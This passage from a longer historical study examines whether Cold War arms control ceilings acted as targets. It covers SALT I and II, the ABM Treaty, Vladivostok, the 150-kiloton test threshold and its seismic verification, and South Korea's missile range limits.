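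The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reconstructed the force using papers from a Soviet official's archive and found that by 1978–79 almost 500 MIRVed ICBMs carried more than 3,000 warheads. Meanwhile, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers was falling as the country retired old ones under the exchange rule.

Large missiles with many warheads also made silos look easier to destroy. American analysts in the late 1970s often assumed that the Soviets could soon wipe out about 90 per cent of American ICBMs by firing only 210 of their own. With ten warheads each, those missiles would carry 2,100, almost exactly two for each of the 1,054 American silos. Podvig's archival figures indicate that Soviet missiles of that generation were less accurate than the Americans thought. They typically missed by 350 to 400 metres,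 compared with American estimates of 220 to 280, and by his calculation the Soviet force barely reached the supposed capability in 1991. But the freeze on launchers did nothing to prevent the fear, which helped to justify new American missiles.

### Why MIRV stayed out

Each side proposed limits on MIRV that suited itself. The Americans wanted to ban testing and deployment, because they could watch flight tests from outside. The Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment, but refused the inspectors needed to check such a ban.

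The gap in MIRV technology explains much of why SALT I left warheads unlimited. The talks should have opened in the autumn of 1968 but were delayed by a year. According to *SALT Treaties*, the United States successfully tested MIRVs during that delay, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union. A ban on tests would then have left the Americans with a proven weapon in reserve and the Soviets with none. A ban on production alone would have let the Soviets keep testing until they caught up, and the Americans would have had to trust them not to build MIRVs.

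William Van Cleave, who had advised the American delegation, doubted that Washington's offer was serious. In testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973), he said the government had proposed MIRV limits that it could see were non-negotiable, quickly dropped them, and probably wanted a record to show Congress and the public. Van Cleave was a severe critic of the talks, while Kissinger's office, which blamed the Soviets, was defending its own agreement. Both accounts could be true, since a government can make an offer it expects the other side to refuse.

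The dates suggest that the launcher freeze did not push the two countries into MIRVs the way the 10,000-ton limit pushed some navies into larger cruisers. American deployment began 21 months before the signing. Podvig dates the start of work on all three Soviet MIRVed ICBMs to 1969 and 1970, when the talks had barely begun. Even the Heritage Foundation, which attacked the agreement and complained that Moscow had used it to legitimise a build-up, described that build-up as already begun.

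In May 1972 Kissinger's office expected the Minuteman force to end up with about 2,100 warheads, which is the total for 550 missiles with three warheads each and 450 with one. The office also noted that the United States could add nearly 1,000 more by converting the remaining Minuteman missiles to carry MIRVs if the Soviets deployed MIRVs extensively. The Soviets did, and no treaty in force limited warheads, but in 1979 the United States still had 550 MIRVed ICBMs, the number the Air Force had planned before the treaty.

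Soviet numbers are harder to judge. Moscow chose MIRVed missiles in hardened silos during an internal dispute around 1970, but it decided how many to deploy only after the freeze was in place. Since it could not dig more silos, it had an obvious reason to get more from each one, and the SS-19 suggests that this influenced Soviet designers. By the time SALT II set ceilings on MIRVed missiles, both sides had hundreds of them.

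SALT I also left out bombers, because the Soviets wanted to count American aircraft based in Europe and the Americans did not. The United States had about 450 B-52s and planned to fit about 280 of them with up to 20 short-range missiles each. The Soviets had some 190 heavy bombers. A 1973 NATO briefing paper observed that, apart from silo size, the agreement put no significant limits on the quality of missiles and no limits at all on bombers or cruise missiles.

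### A defence ceiling that nobody wanted to fill

The ABM Treaty allowed both countries far more missile defence than they built. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a national defence. The treaty text (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) allows 100 interceptor missiles at the silo area. The limit at the capital was also 100, so each side could have 200.

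The Soviet Union was building a defence of Moscow and the United States one near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Neither had much interest in the second site the treaty allowed it. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, the Soviets had no interest in defending missile silos, Congress would not pay to defend Washington, and negotiators had discussed deferring the unbuilt sites even before the treaty was signed. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that limited each side to one area and 100 interceptors. Congress soon shut down Grand Forks, while the Soviets kept their defence of Moscow.

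Most of the Safeguard programme existed only on paper, like the cruisers that Congress authorised in 1929 and did not fund. The ceiling therefore looks like a deep cut only when compared with American plans, which called for up to twelve complexes. Kissinger's office admitted that Congress would not have approved the full system under any circumstances, and that even a four-site version drew support mainly as a "bargaining chip".

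The ceiling on Soviet defences did matter to the Americans. The same notes called it critically important, because American missiles had to get through those defences. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* uses the treaty as its main example of an agreement that served several aims at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. American officials had justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, yet the Air Force went on installing Minuteman IIIs for a year after the protocol had held those defences to 100 interceptors. This fits poorly with the idea that arms programmes respond closely to each other.

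The ceiling became a constraint decades later, when an American government wanted a wider missile defence. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002. According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, builders broke ground a few days later at Delta Junction, Alaska, on a missile defence site that the treaty had prohibited.

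## Equal ceilings at Vladivostok and in SALT II, 1974–1986

Senator Henry Jackson thought the Interim Agreement of 1972 gave the Soviet Union too many launchers. The Nixon administration told Congress that the United States could accept fewer because it was ahead in MIRVs, long-range bombers, overseas bases and technology generally. According to a press article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), Jackson answered that nobody could freeze technology and that it "cannot substitute for numbers" in a permanent treaty.

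Jackson turned this view into an amendment to the resolution in which Congress approved the agreement. The amendment asked the President to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet ones (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Nixon approved the resolution (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 92-448*, 1972) on 30 September 1972. The amendment was only a request, but few senators could oppose it, and Jackson expected it to strengthen the American negotiators and give him a standard for judging whatever treaty they brought back.

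The American force was smaller than the Soviet one, so an equal ceiling was likely to leave it more room to grow.

### One number for two forces

Gerald Ford succeeded Nixon in August 1974 and met Brezhnev near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November. The White House's *Joint U.S.-Soviet Statement* (1974) reported that they had discussed further limits on strategic arms in detail, and Ford released the numbers on 2 December. Each side could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The limits would last through 1985, and a full treaty was to follow.

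The room left under the ceiling depended on which bombers were counted. *SALT Fact Sheet* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, 1974), by two members of Kissinger's staff, put the American force at 2,300 delivery vehicles and the Soviet force at 2,500. *SALT Two* (Sloss, 1978), an assessment a State Department official wrote soon after the summit, counted about 150 fewer American bombers because it left out the FB-111 and most of the old B-52s in storage.

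| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt | 2,300 | 2,500 |
| Ceiling of 2,400 ÷ that force | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Delivery vehicles, Sloss | 2,147 | 2,548 |
| Ceiling of 2,400 ÷ that force | 1.12 | 0.94 |

By either count, the Soviet Union had to give up 100 to 150 delivery vehicles, while the United States could add 100 to 250.

The ceiling on MIRVed missiles left much more room. The Soviet Union had only just begun to deploy them, so its ratio was too large to mean much. The existing American conversion programme would end with 550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 Poseidons, or 1,046 missiles, a ratio of 1.26. But the Pentagon's plan for 1983 included 600 Minuteman IIIs, 154 of the new MX missile, 480 Poseidons and 216 Tridents, a total of 1,450. The ceiling was 9 per cent below that plan.

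Sloss assumed a different plan and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that 1,320 appeared to suit American programmes. Ten Trident submarines with 24 missiles each would add 240 to the 1,046, for a total of 1,286, so the navy could build all ten without retiring anything. Both calculations are correct, but they differ on whether the MX and the extra Minutemen would be built, and in 1974 Congress had paid for neither at that scale.

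According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1974) meeting on 2 December, Brezhnev had offered in October to accept equal totals from 1985, with a lower American limit of 2,200 until then. Ford had been ready to accept unequal totals for several years if the United States could have more MIRVed missiles and the Soviets accepted a limit on heavy ones. At Vladivostok, Brezhnev agreed to equal totals from the start. Ford told the Council that this gave the United States more flexibility than a limit of 2,200 would have.

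The United States had 2,300 delivery vehicles. It would have had to cut 100 under Brezhnev's October offer, but the equal ceiling it insisted on allowed it to add 100. Jackson was not solely responsible for this, since the American chiefs of staff also wanted equal numbers. Kissinger thought the choice between 2,200 and 2,400 made no difference, because each side could destroy the other many times over at either level. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, asked him not to use that argument in public while they were trying to get a defence budget through Congress.

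### "Up to that ceiling"

Ford held a press conference that evening, and the first reporter to speak said the pact would let the nuclear build-up go ahead. Ford disagreed. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974), he described the ceilings as "well below" the forces the two sides would probably have had by the mid-1980s without an agreement, and said the agreement reduced part of the build-up already under way.

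A reporter then asked whether the United States would therefore spend less on defence. Ford said it would not, and that it had "an obligation" within the two limits "to keep our forces up to that level." A reporter pointed out that the United States had not reached the ceiling and asked whether he meant to stay below it or try to reach it. Ford answered that he intended to stay below it, as agreed, "but we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling." He said his budget would keep the forces "either up to or aimed at that objective."

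In his second answer, Ford probably meant that the United States had an obligation to stay equal, although the answer taken alone makes the ceiling a minimum as well as a maximum. He had just said that equality was the keystone of the agreement and needed adequate spending. The agreement set no lower limit, so he had no obligation to Brezhnev to build up to the ceiling. When a reporter later asked what reaching the ceiling would cost and when the country would get there, Ford gave no date and did not commit to any extra delivery vehicles. He pointed to the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine, which were already in the programme, and expected strategic spending to stay about the same after inflation.

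He had been blunter in private that morning, when he told the Council that, having set a cap, they would have to "fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level." Kissinger said that if Congress refused, it would be "buying perceived inferiority", and that all their arguments for the defence programme still applied. He also feared that the Soviets might let the talks stall before the treaty was complete if they saw no chance of the Americans reaching the agreed levels, so he opposed any cut to Schlesinger's budget inside the executive branch, saying that "the levels permit us to go up."

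These minutes are some of the best evidence in the nuclear cases that officials used a ceiling as a target. The participants had no public audience to impress and were discussing how to win money, but the money was for programmes they already had. Schlesinger wanted a total defence budget of $94.6 billion, the White House budget office wanted about $93 billion, and much of the difference came from inflation.

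On 14 December, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt recommended that the White House send newspaper editors a fact sheet without the transcripts of Ford's and Schlesinger's press conferences, because the transcripts contained some inaccuracies that might mislead. They did not list the inaccuracies. Their fact sheet stated that the agreement "itself requires no additional programs", which is hard to reconcile with an obligation to stay up to the ceiling.

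The military was closer to Ford's first version. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an audience of defence electronics specialists that the country must ensure its arsenal was adequate within the agreed limits until the two sides could negotiate reductions. A wire report in The Press, *U.S. view of Vladivostok* (1974), interpreted this as support for a build-up. That was a reasonable reading, but "build-up" was the reporter's word, and Brown did not say what he wanted to build.

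### Two complaints that do not fit together

Critics of the accord made two charges. One was that the ceiling changed nothing. Aviation Week (1974), the aerospace trade magazine, wrote in an editorial that both countries could do "pretty much what they already contemplated." In *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* (1975), the Harvard biochemist and arms control specialist Paul Doty also found that the accord put no substantial control on any existing or planned weapon. He thought the two sides had been able to agree only because they picked numbers high enough to put off the hard problems.

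Critics also charged that the ceiling would cause a build-up. Sloss reported the argument that a ceiling of 2,400 was so far above the useful American force that the United States would have to start major new programmes just to reach it.

The ceiling could not have caused building that both countries already planned, but each charge could be right about a different part of the accord. For MIRVs, American plans exceeded the ceiling on paper and probably matched it in practice. For delivery vehicles, the United States had no plan to grow. It had decided in the late 1960s to add warheads instead of launchers, and Sloss thought it could exceed 2,400 only by keeping old bombers and submarines in service. The ceiling was therefore most likely to act as a target for delivery vehicles.

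Sloss also sorted the critics by their politics. Supporters of arms control wanted lower limits and many more restrictions on the quality of weapons. Hawks expected the high limits to encourage a competition that the Soviets would win with their larger missiles. A smaller group rejected the usual picture of an arms race and doubted that the accord would either restrain the two countries or spur them on. Sloss was closest to this last group and thought even limits 25 per cent lower would have made little strategic difference. The accord limited how many missiles planners had to fear, but by then their worst cases concerned accuracy, submarine detection and the number of warheads on each missile, which it did not limit.

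Reporters noticed the same gap, and one asked Ford how he could call the accord a cap when it limited neither warheads per missile nor throw weight, the load a missile can carry. Ford replied that the American military could choose bigger missiles if it wanted them, and that he considered this freedom one of the accord's benefits. The fact sheet gave the example of a new missile with three times Minuteman's throw weight that would fit in the same silos.

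### From Vladivostok to Vienna

The treaty took more than four more years to complete. Negotiators disagreed about American cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft that fly to their targets, and about the Soviet bomber that NATO named Backfire. Jimmy Carter, who became President in January 1977, also wanted lower ceilings. According to the historian Matthew Oyos, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took two offers to Moscow that March, one to reduce the Vladivostok numbers by about a tenth and the other to cut both arsenals far more deeply. The deeper plan would have limited each side to 550 MIRVed ICBMs, the number the United States had.

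Brezhnev refused both. According to the State Department's history of the period, he balked at discarding a package that had been so hard to negotiate. The two leaders had already settled on 2,400, so seeking a lower figure meant reopening an agreement, and the Soviets treated the attempt as bad faith. At the signing in Vienna, Carter asked for further cuts of 5 per cent a year, and the Soviets refused again.

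Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. The text, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, sets four nested ceilings. The overall ceiling on delivery vehicles would start at 2,400 and fall to 2,250 in 1981. Within it, each side could have a combined 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. No more than 1,200 of those could be MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 could be MIRVed ICBMs. The 1,320 limit from Vladivostok had become tighter because it now also counted cruise-missile bombers.

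On the day of signing, each government declared its forces. The table gives those declarations as FAS reproduces them, with totals and ratios calculated from them.

| Ceiling | United States, June 1979 | Headroom | Soviet Union, June 1979 | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 delivery vehicles | 2,283 | 1.05 | 2,504 | 0.96 |
| 2,250 delivery vehicles, from 1981 | 2,283 | 0.99 | 2,504 | 0.90 |
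| 1,320 MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers | 1,049 | 1.26 | 752 | 1.76 |
| 1,200 MIRVed missiles | 1,046 | 1.15 | 752 | 1.60 |
| 820 MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 1.49 | 608 | 1.35 |

The treaty would have cut the number of delivery vehicles while letting both sides put MIRVs on many more of them. To reach the ceiling of 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 and the United States 33. The treaty counted old American bombers in storage, so the United States would have given up little by making its cut.

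The first row also shows that the United States did not build up to the ceiling, despite the obligation Ford had described. In late 1974 it had about 2,300 delivery vehicles and room for 100 more. Four and a half years later, after budgets from both Ford and Carter, it had 2,283.

### Limits on the missiles themselves

SALT II also restricted designs, which the earlier agreements had hardly done. Each side could introduce only one new type of ICBM, and it had to be light. No ICBM could carry more than ten warheads, and no submarine missile more than fourteen. Existing types could not carry more warheads than had already been flight-tested on them.

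The negotiators closed the loophole in the silo rule too. Under the Interim Agreement, a designer who enlarged a silo's width and depth by 15 per cent each gained about half as much volume again. SALT II limited the increase in volume itself to 32 per cent, which is what a silo gains if only its width grows by 15 per cent:

$$1.15^2 \approx 1.32$$

Counting MIRVed missiles was still difficult because the same type of missile could carry one warhead or several, and the Soviets had tested their heavy SS-18 both ways. Under SALT II, any launcher of a type that a country had developed and tested for MIRVed missiles counted as MIRVed, whatever was inside it. Sloss had suggested such a rule and expected the Soviets to resist it. The rule was easy to check, but it also gave countries a reason to use the limit fully. An SS-18 took up one of the 820 places whether it carried one warhead or ten, so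 keeping a single warhead on it meant giving up nine without freeing a place.

Some competition moved outside the ceilings, though the governments tried to limit it. The Soviet Backfire bomber did not count toward the ceilings, but Brezhnev assured Carter in writing that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range, and he confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. A short-term protocol barred both sides from deploying long-range cruise missiles on ships or on land. The United States could still put them on bombers, up to an average of 28 per aircraft.

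### Seven years without ratification

The treaty never came into force. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its vote. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but he too promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviets did the same. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that both countries honoured the treaty's terms until 1986.

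Because SALT II was not in force, neither country had to make the cuts to 2,400 and 2,250, and the Soviet Union did not. It kept roughly the 2,504 delivery vehicles it had declared in Vienna and treated that number as its limit. The ceilings that left room to build still applied in full.

The Soviet Union moved towards the innermost ceiling quickly. It had 576 MIRVed ICBM launchers in November 1978 and 608 the following June, a rate of about 50 a year, which would have taken it to 820 in about four years. By the middle of the 1980s it had 150 SS-17s, 308 SS-18s and 360 SS-19s, or 818 in all. At four, ten and six warheads each, they could carry

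$$150 \times 4 + 308 \times 10 + 360 \times 6 = 5{,}840 \text{ warheads}$$

The Soviet Union probably did not stop two short of the limit by coincidence. Soviet planners may have wanted to build more and stopped because of the treaty, or they may have asked for a ceiling that matched what they already meant to build. Only Soviet planning papers could show which.

New missiles still replaced old ones. The unsigned June 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times gives a small example. The Soviets had deployed 72 single-warhead SS-25s and destroyed 72 older SS-11s to stay under the total. American officials called the SS-25 a second new type and therefore a violation, while the Soviets called it an improved SS-13, which the treaty allowed.

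The American force ran into the ceilings from 1985, as Trident submarines entered service. Each carried 24 missiles. When the seventh was ready for sea trials, the number of MIRVed missiles would have been

$$550 + 496 + 7 \times 24 = 1{,}214$$

The seventh Trident submarine brought the United States to 1,214 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, 14 over the SALT II limit of 1,200. Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle a Poseidon submarine with 16 tubes, which cut the total to 1,198. When the eighth Trident followed in 1986, the navy retired two more Poseidons, leaving 1,190. With 130 cruise-missile bombers, the United States was then exactly at the treaty's combined limit of 1,320.

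On 28 November 1986 the Air Force put its 131st cruise-missile B-52 into service, which took the United States over the limit. Reagan had announced in May that he would no longer base American forces on SALT standards, citing Soviet violations. The opinion article argued that the alleged violations concerned the SS-25 and the encoding of missile-test data, not the main numerical limits. It also noted that Reagan had already retired Poseidons for economic and military reasons. That makes the two later retirements weaker evidence that the ceiling was working. The 1985 retirement is stronger evidence, since the navy gave up a serviceable submarine to stay below a numerical limit.

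### What happened when the limits lapsed

The article predicted that the Soviet Union would take advantage. Without the ceilings, it could deploy its new mobile missiles, the SS-24 and SS-25, in addition to its old ones. It could also load each of its 308 SS-18s with at least 20 warheads instead of ten, adding more than 3,000 in all.

In September 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data for their next treaty. The Soviet Union declared 2,500 delivery vehicles, four fewer than in 1979, and 1,398 ICBMs, the same number as in 1979. By then it had deployed 288 SS-25s and 89 SS-24s, and it had kept retiring an old missile for each new one although nothing obliged it to. Its MIRVed ICBMs had fallen from 818 to 744, and the SS-18 still counted as a ten-warhead missile.

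If the SALT ceilings had been holding the Soviet Union down, it should have built more after 1986. Its behaviour suggests that they were not restraining it much by then, but there are other explanations. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the armed forces, and new missiles would have spoiled the talks on deeper cuts, which were making progress. The Soviet Union also kept saying that it would respect the SALT limits for the time being. The evidence is therefore more informative about the late 1980s than about 1979, when Soviet factories were busier and Brezhnev was in charge.

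On 2 December 1974 Ford told the National Security Council that the low, middle and high intelligence estimates of Soviet forces were all above the ceiling of 2,400. William Colby, the director of the CIA, said the estimates for MIRVed missiles were also above their ceiling. Kissinger added that the Soviets had once asked for 1,000 MIRVed missiles under a five-year agreement, which he took to be their minimum programme. The Soviets were also planning at least 200 mobile missiles, which would now have to fit under the overall ceiling.

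If those estimates were right, the Vladivostok ceiling cut a future Soviet force, much as the Washington limits cut the planned battleship fleets. But when Ford asked how much of this he could release, Colby warned that many of the projections were matters of judgement and open to attack. Sloss doubted them from the outside. He thought the new Soviet ICBMs looked like replacements, saw no military use for many more than 950 submarine missiles, and noted that the only bomber in production was Backfire, which the accord did not cover. He gave the MIRV ceiling more credit, because the Soviets needed to deploy about 120 missiles a year to reach 1,320 by the end of 1985 and had deployed 250 to 300 a year at their peak in the 1960s.

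Eleven years later, the intelligence agencies were still making separate forecasts for a Soviet Union with and without arms limits. Robert Gates and Lawrence Gershwin of the CIA told the Senate in June 1985 that the Soviet Union had about 9,000 strategic warheads. They expected it to have more than 12,000 by 1990 if it kept to about 2,500 missiles and bombers. By the mid-1990s, they thought it could have between 16,000 and 21,000, with the higher number assuming no arms control. In 1990 the Soviets declared about 10,300 under the new treaty's counting rules, which understate the weapons on bombers. Even the 1990 forecast with limits was therefore probably too high, and the Soviet Union collapsed before anyone could check the forecasts for the mid-1990s. Forecasts like these are weak evidence of what a treaty prevented, because the agencies tended to assume that Soviet factories would keep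 running at full speed.

### Managed competition

Later writers have disagreed more about what the two governments wanted from the ceilings than about the numbers themselves. In his 1985 article, Schelling argued that the negotiators went wrong only after 1972. Cameron recounts that Schelling thought the agreements of that year fitted his idea of arms control, since they froze launchers at rough parity and kept both countries open to retaliation. The December 1974 minutes support Schelling on one point, because Kissinger and Ford discussed the ceiling that morning mostly as a reason to protect a budget and hardly at all as a way to make a first strike less attractive.

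On the conservative side, Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, stresses that Soviet strategic weapons grew from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. He adds that the Nixon and Carter administrations presented their SALT agreements as good for American security only if Congress paid for key new weapons. That bargain resembles the one Japan's government made with its navy over the London treaty in 1930. In both countries the new spending came from the politics of winning approval for a ceiling, and it could have happened with the ceiling at a different level. Trachtenberg's growth figures show that SALT did not stop the Soviet build-up, but they are weaker evidence about its cause, because most of the programmes behind it were older than the ceilings.

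Some recent historians think that American officials never meant SALT to stop the competition. *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, summarises their argument that Washington wanted to limit the Soviet advantage in numbers while leaving its own lead in accuracy and other technology unrestricted. The makeup of the two sides' forces gives this some support. In 1980 the United States estimated that 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads were on ICBMs, compared with 24 per cent of its own. A ceiling of 820 on MIRVed ICBMs therefore mainly constrained the Soviet Union. The United States stayed at 550 MIRVed ICBMs, although the Pentagon's 1974 plan had listed 754.

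Cameron also thinks that the two governments shared an interest in preserving their dominance over other states and avoiding a war with each other, and that the Americans had to reassure allies and suspicious senators that they would keep modernising. On this reading it was reasonable to accept a high ceiling to get an agreement, because a lower one would have lost each leader the support of his own generals. Kissinger made a similar point to the Council when he said that for Brezhnev "every weapon comes out of somebody's pocket". He also thought the Americans could have won a lower limit on MIRVs only with a big programme of their own to bargain with.

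The competitive and cooperative readings both explain why the ceilings were high, and neither depends on the ceilings having caused much building. Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass reached a similar conclusion in *Superpower Arms Control* (1987), a collection of Harvard case studies. They found that the agreements had done less good than supporters had hoped and less harm than critics had feared. SALT II fits that conclusion fairly well on delivery vehicles, where the American total drifted down under the ceiling although a President had promised to keep it at the ceiling. It fits less well on MIRVs, where the US Navy scrapped a submarine to stay under one limit and the Soviet Union stopped two launchers short of another.

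## Limits on explosive yield and missile range, 1974–2021

SALT mostly limited how many missiles each side could have. Other agreements of the period limited what a single weapon could do, as the 10,000-ton clause had done for cruisers. At the Moscow summit of July 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15. A 1963 treaty had already ended American and Soviet tests above ground, under water and in space.

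A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left the leaders to settle the yield limit. The delegate expected a figure between 100 and 300 kilotons and thought other governments would object to a limit that allowed one-megaton tests.

Both countries used the time before the limit took effect on 31 March 1976 to test large weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) records "a series of high-yield tests" that March, with yield bands as high as 1,000 kilotons. In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, the Columbia University seismologist Sykes (1991) counts several Soviet tests of 500 kilotons or more in the Arctic between the signing and the start date. Both countries therefore had a headroom ratio well below 1 for their largest weapons.

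### Tests just below 150 kilotons

Seismologists estimate the yield of a foreign test from the strength of its seismic waves. Sykes did this for the Shagan River site in Kazakhstan and found that Soviet yields between 1976 and mid-1988 clustered around 40, 88 and 138 kilotons. He attributed the highest cluster mainly to the treaty limit. The earlier record supports this explanation, since from 1970 until June 1979 the Soviet Union conducted only three tests between 120 and 400 kilotons at any site, all in 1972 and 1973.

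American tests also clustered near the limit. Kidder, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, published the distribution of their yields for 1980 to 1984 in *Militarily Significant Nuclear Explosive Yields* (1985). The shares in this table come from those cumulative figures.

| Yield of US test, 1980–84 | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Under 1 kiloton | 5% |
| 1 to 5 kilotons | 13% |
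| 5 to 20 kilotons | 44% |
| 20 to 50 kilotons | 12% |
| 50 to 150 kilotons | 26% |

Within these bands, Kidder found that the number of tests peaked at yields around 10 kilotons and again near 150. The second peak arose partly because strategic warheads were tested at reduced yield, since full-yield tests would have broken the limit. The Department of Energy has since released a few exact yields, including 143 kilotons for a test in September 1983.

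The weapons laboratories therefore came down to the 150-kiloton limit from much larger tests, whereas most navies had built up to the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers. The laboratories also continued to conduct most of their tests below 20 kilotons, because small warheads have their own uses and designers gain nothing by making the tests bigger. Navies had a reason to build to the limit, since a small cruiser might have to fight a large one.

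The treaty limited tests and left the yield of the weapons themselves free. John Pike, in the same journal issue as Kidder, wrote that a new warhead design needs a test at full yield or at perhaps 25 to 33 per cent of it. On that rule of thumb, a laboratory could develop a warhead of between

$$\frac{150}{0.33} \approx 450 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{150}{0.25} = 600 \text{ kilotons}$$

without breaking the limit. The treaty still had some effect on designs, and in Sykes's *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, a 1987 article in *Scientific American*, the recalculated yields led to the conclusion that compliance had restrained Soviet work on strategic warheads.

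The laboratories showed little interest in tests below one kiloton while larger ones were legal, but Kidder expected a marked increase in these small tests if the limit were lowered to one kiloton. Livermore had already studied a reusable underground chamber for explosions of up to 300 tons. It could have handled one a week, more than double the American testing rate at the time.

### Uncertain yields and the charge of cheating

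A threshold needs a measurement, and for years American officials measured Soviet tests badly. The relation that Sykes used for Shagan River is roughly

$$m_b = 4.48 + 0.79 \log_{10} Y$$

where *m<sub>b</sub>* is the magnitude of the waves that travel through the earth's interior and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The United States had worked out its own version mainly from explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the test site absorbs much of the energy. The rock under Kazakhstan is old and cold and transmits the waves well, so the same explosion there registers about 0.35 magnitude units higher. An analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate a Soviet yield by a factor of

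$$10^{0.35/0.79} \approx 2.8$$

and would read a legal 150-kiloton test as about 420 kilotons.

Government scientists knew of the difference. According to Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey, whom the journal also quotes, officials accepted that the correction was necessary but, for "some obscure reason", adopted only half of it. With half the correction, a 150-kiloton explosion would still be estimated at about 250 kilotons.

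The Reagan administration broke off talks on a complete test ban in 1982, partly because it believed that the Soviet Union was cheating. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in 1985 that most people now admitted the charge was mistaken. But in March 1987 the President's report to Congress still called a number of Soviet tests "a likely violation".

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the correction. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Measurement error would produce this result if both countries complied. If a country repeatedly tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates will be higher. With the factor-of-two uncertainty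 that officials usually cited, an estimate of 150 kilotons meant only that the yield was probably between 75 and 300.

Those who suspected cheating also pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had become much bigger about two years after the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment reported another explanation, that the Soviets had moved their big tests there from the Arctic. Sykes later estimated the yields of five tests at between 157 and 170 kilotons. All five were consistent with compliance, though he could not exclude a breach of 10 per cent or less.

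Ratification would have helped, since the treaty's protocol required the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests. But the Senate withheld its consent, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields. To address those doubts, each government let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions on site in 1988. According to a newspaper report that Sykes cites, American instruments measured the Soviet test at 115 kilotons and Soviet instruments measured it at 122. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990 with new verification rules.

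The United States stopped testing in 1992 while the yield limit was still in force, so its history cannot show what the laboratories would have done without the limit. Range limits are better evidence because governments have raised some and abandoned others.

### South Korea's range limit, 1979–2021

In 1979 South Korea agreed to build no ballistic missiles with a range above 180 kilometres or a payload above 500 kilograms, in exchange for American missile technology. Yang Nak-gyu, a South Korean military reporter, writes in *South Korea Regains Missile Sovereignty... 'Monster Missile' Emerges* that Washington was worried about an arms race in the region.

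The two governments then raised the range limit to 300 kilometres in 2001 and 800 kilometres in 2012, and dropped the payload limit in 2017, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Termination of the Revised ROK Missile Guidelines*. Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021) dates the first increase to 1997, but the Carnegie Endowment (2020) also gives 2001 and links the increase to South Korea's entry that year into the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restricts missile exports. The table compares the published range of each Hyunmoo ballistic missile with the limit in force when South Korea developed it.

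| Missile | Range (km) | Range limit (km) | Range ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyunmoo-1 | 180 | 180 | 1.0 |
| Hyunmoo-2A | 300 | 300 | 1.0 |
| Hyunmoo-2B | 500 | 800 | 0.6 |
| Hyunmoo-2C | 800 | 800 | 1.0 |
| Hyunmoo-4 | 800, with a 2-ton warhead | 800, no payload limit | 1.0 |

Four of the five missiles have exactly the range that the guidelines allowed. But the table alone cannot show whether the guidelines led South Korea to want a range of 800 kilometres or allowed that range because South Korea already wanted it.

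The order of events favours the second explanation. In 2010 North Korea sank the corvette *Cheonan* and shelled Yeonpyeong Island. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Seoul then asked for a longer range so that it could strike back without American help, and that a missile with a range of 800 kilometres could reach all of North Korea from Daegu, in the south of South Korea. The old limit had been restricting South Korea, and the new one served a military purpose that already existed. Kim (2021), in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*, likewise describes the end of the guidelines as a step "long sought by Seoul".

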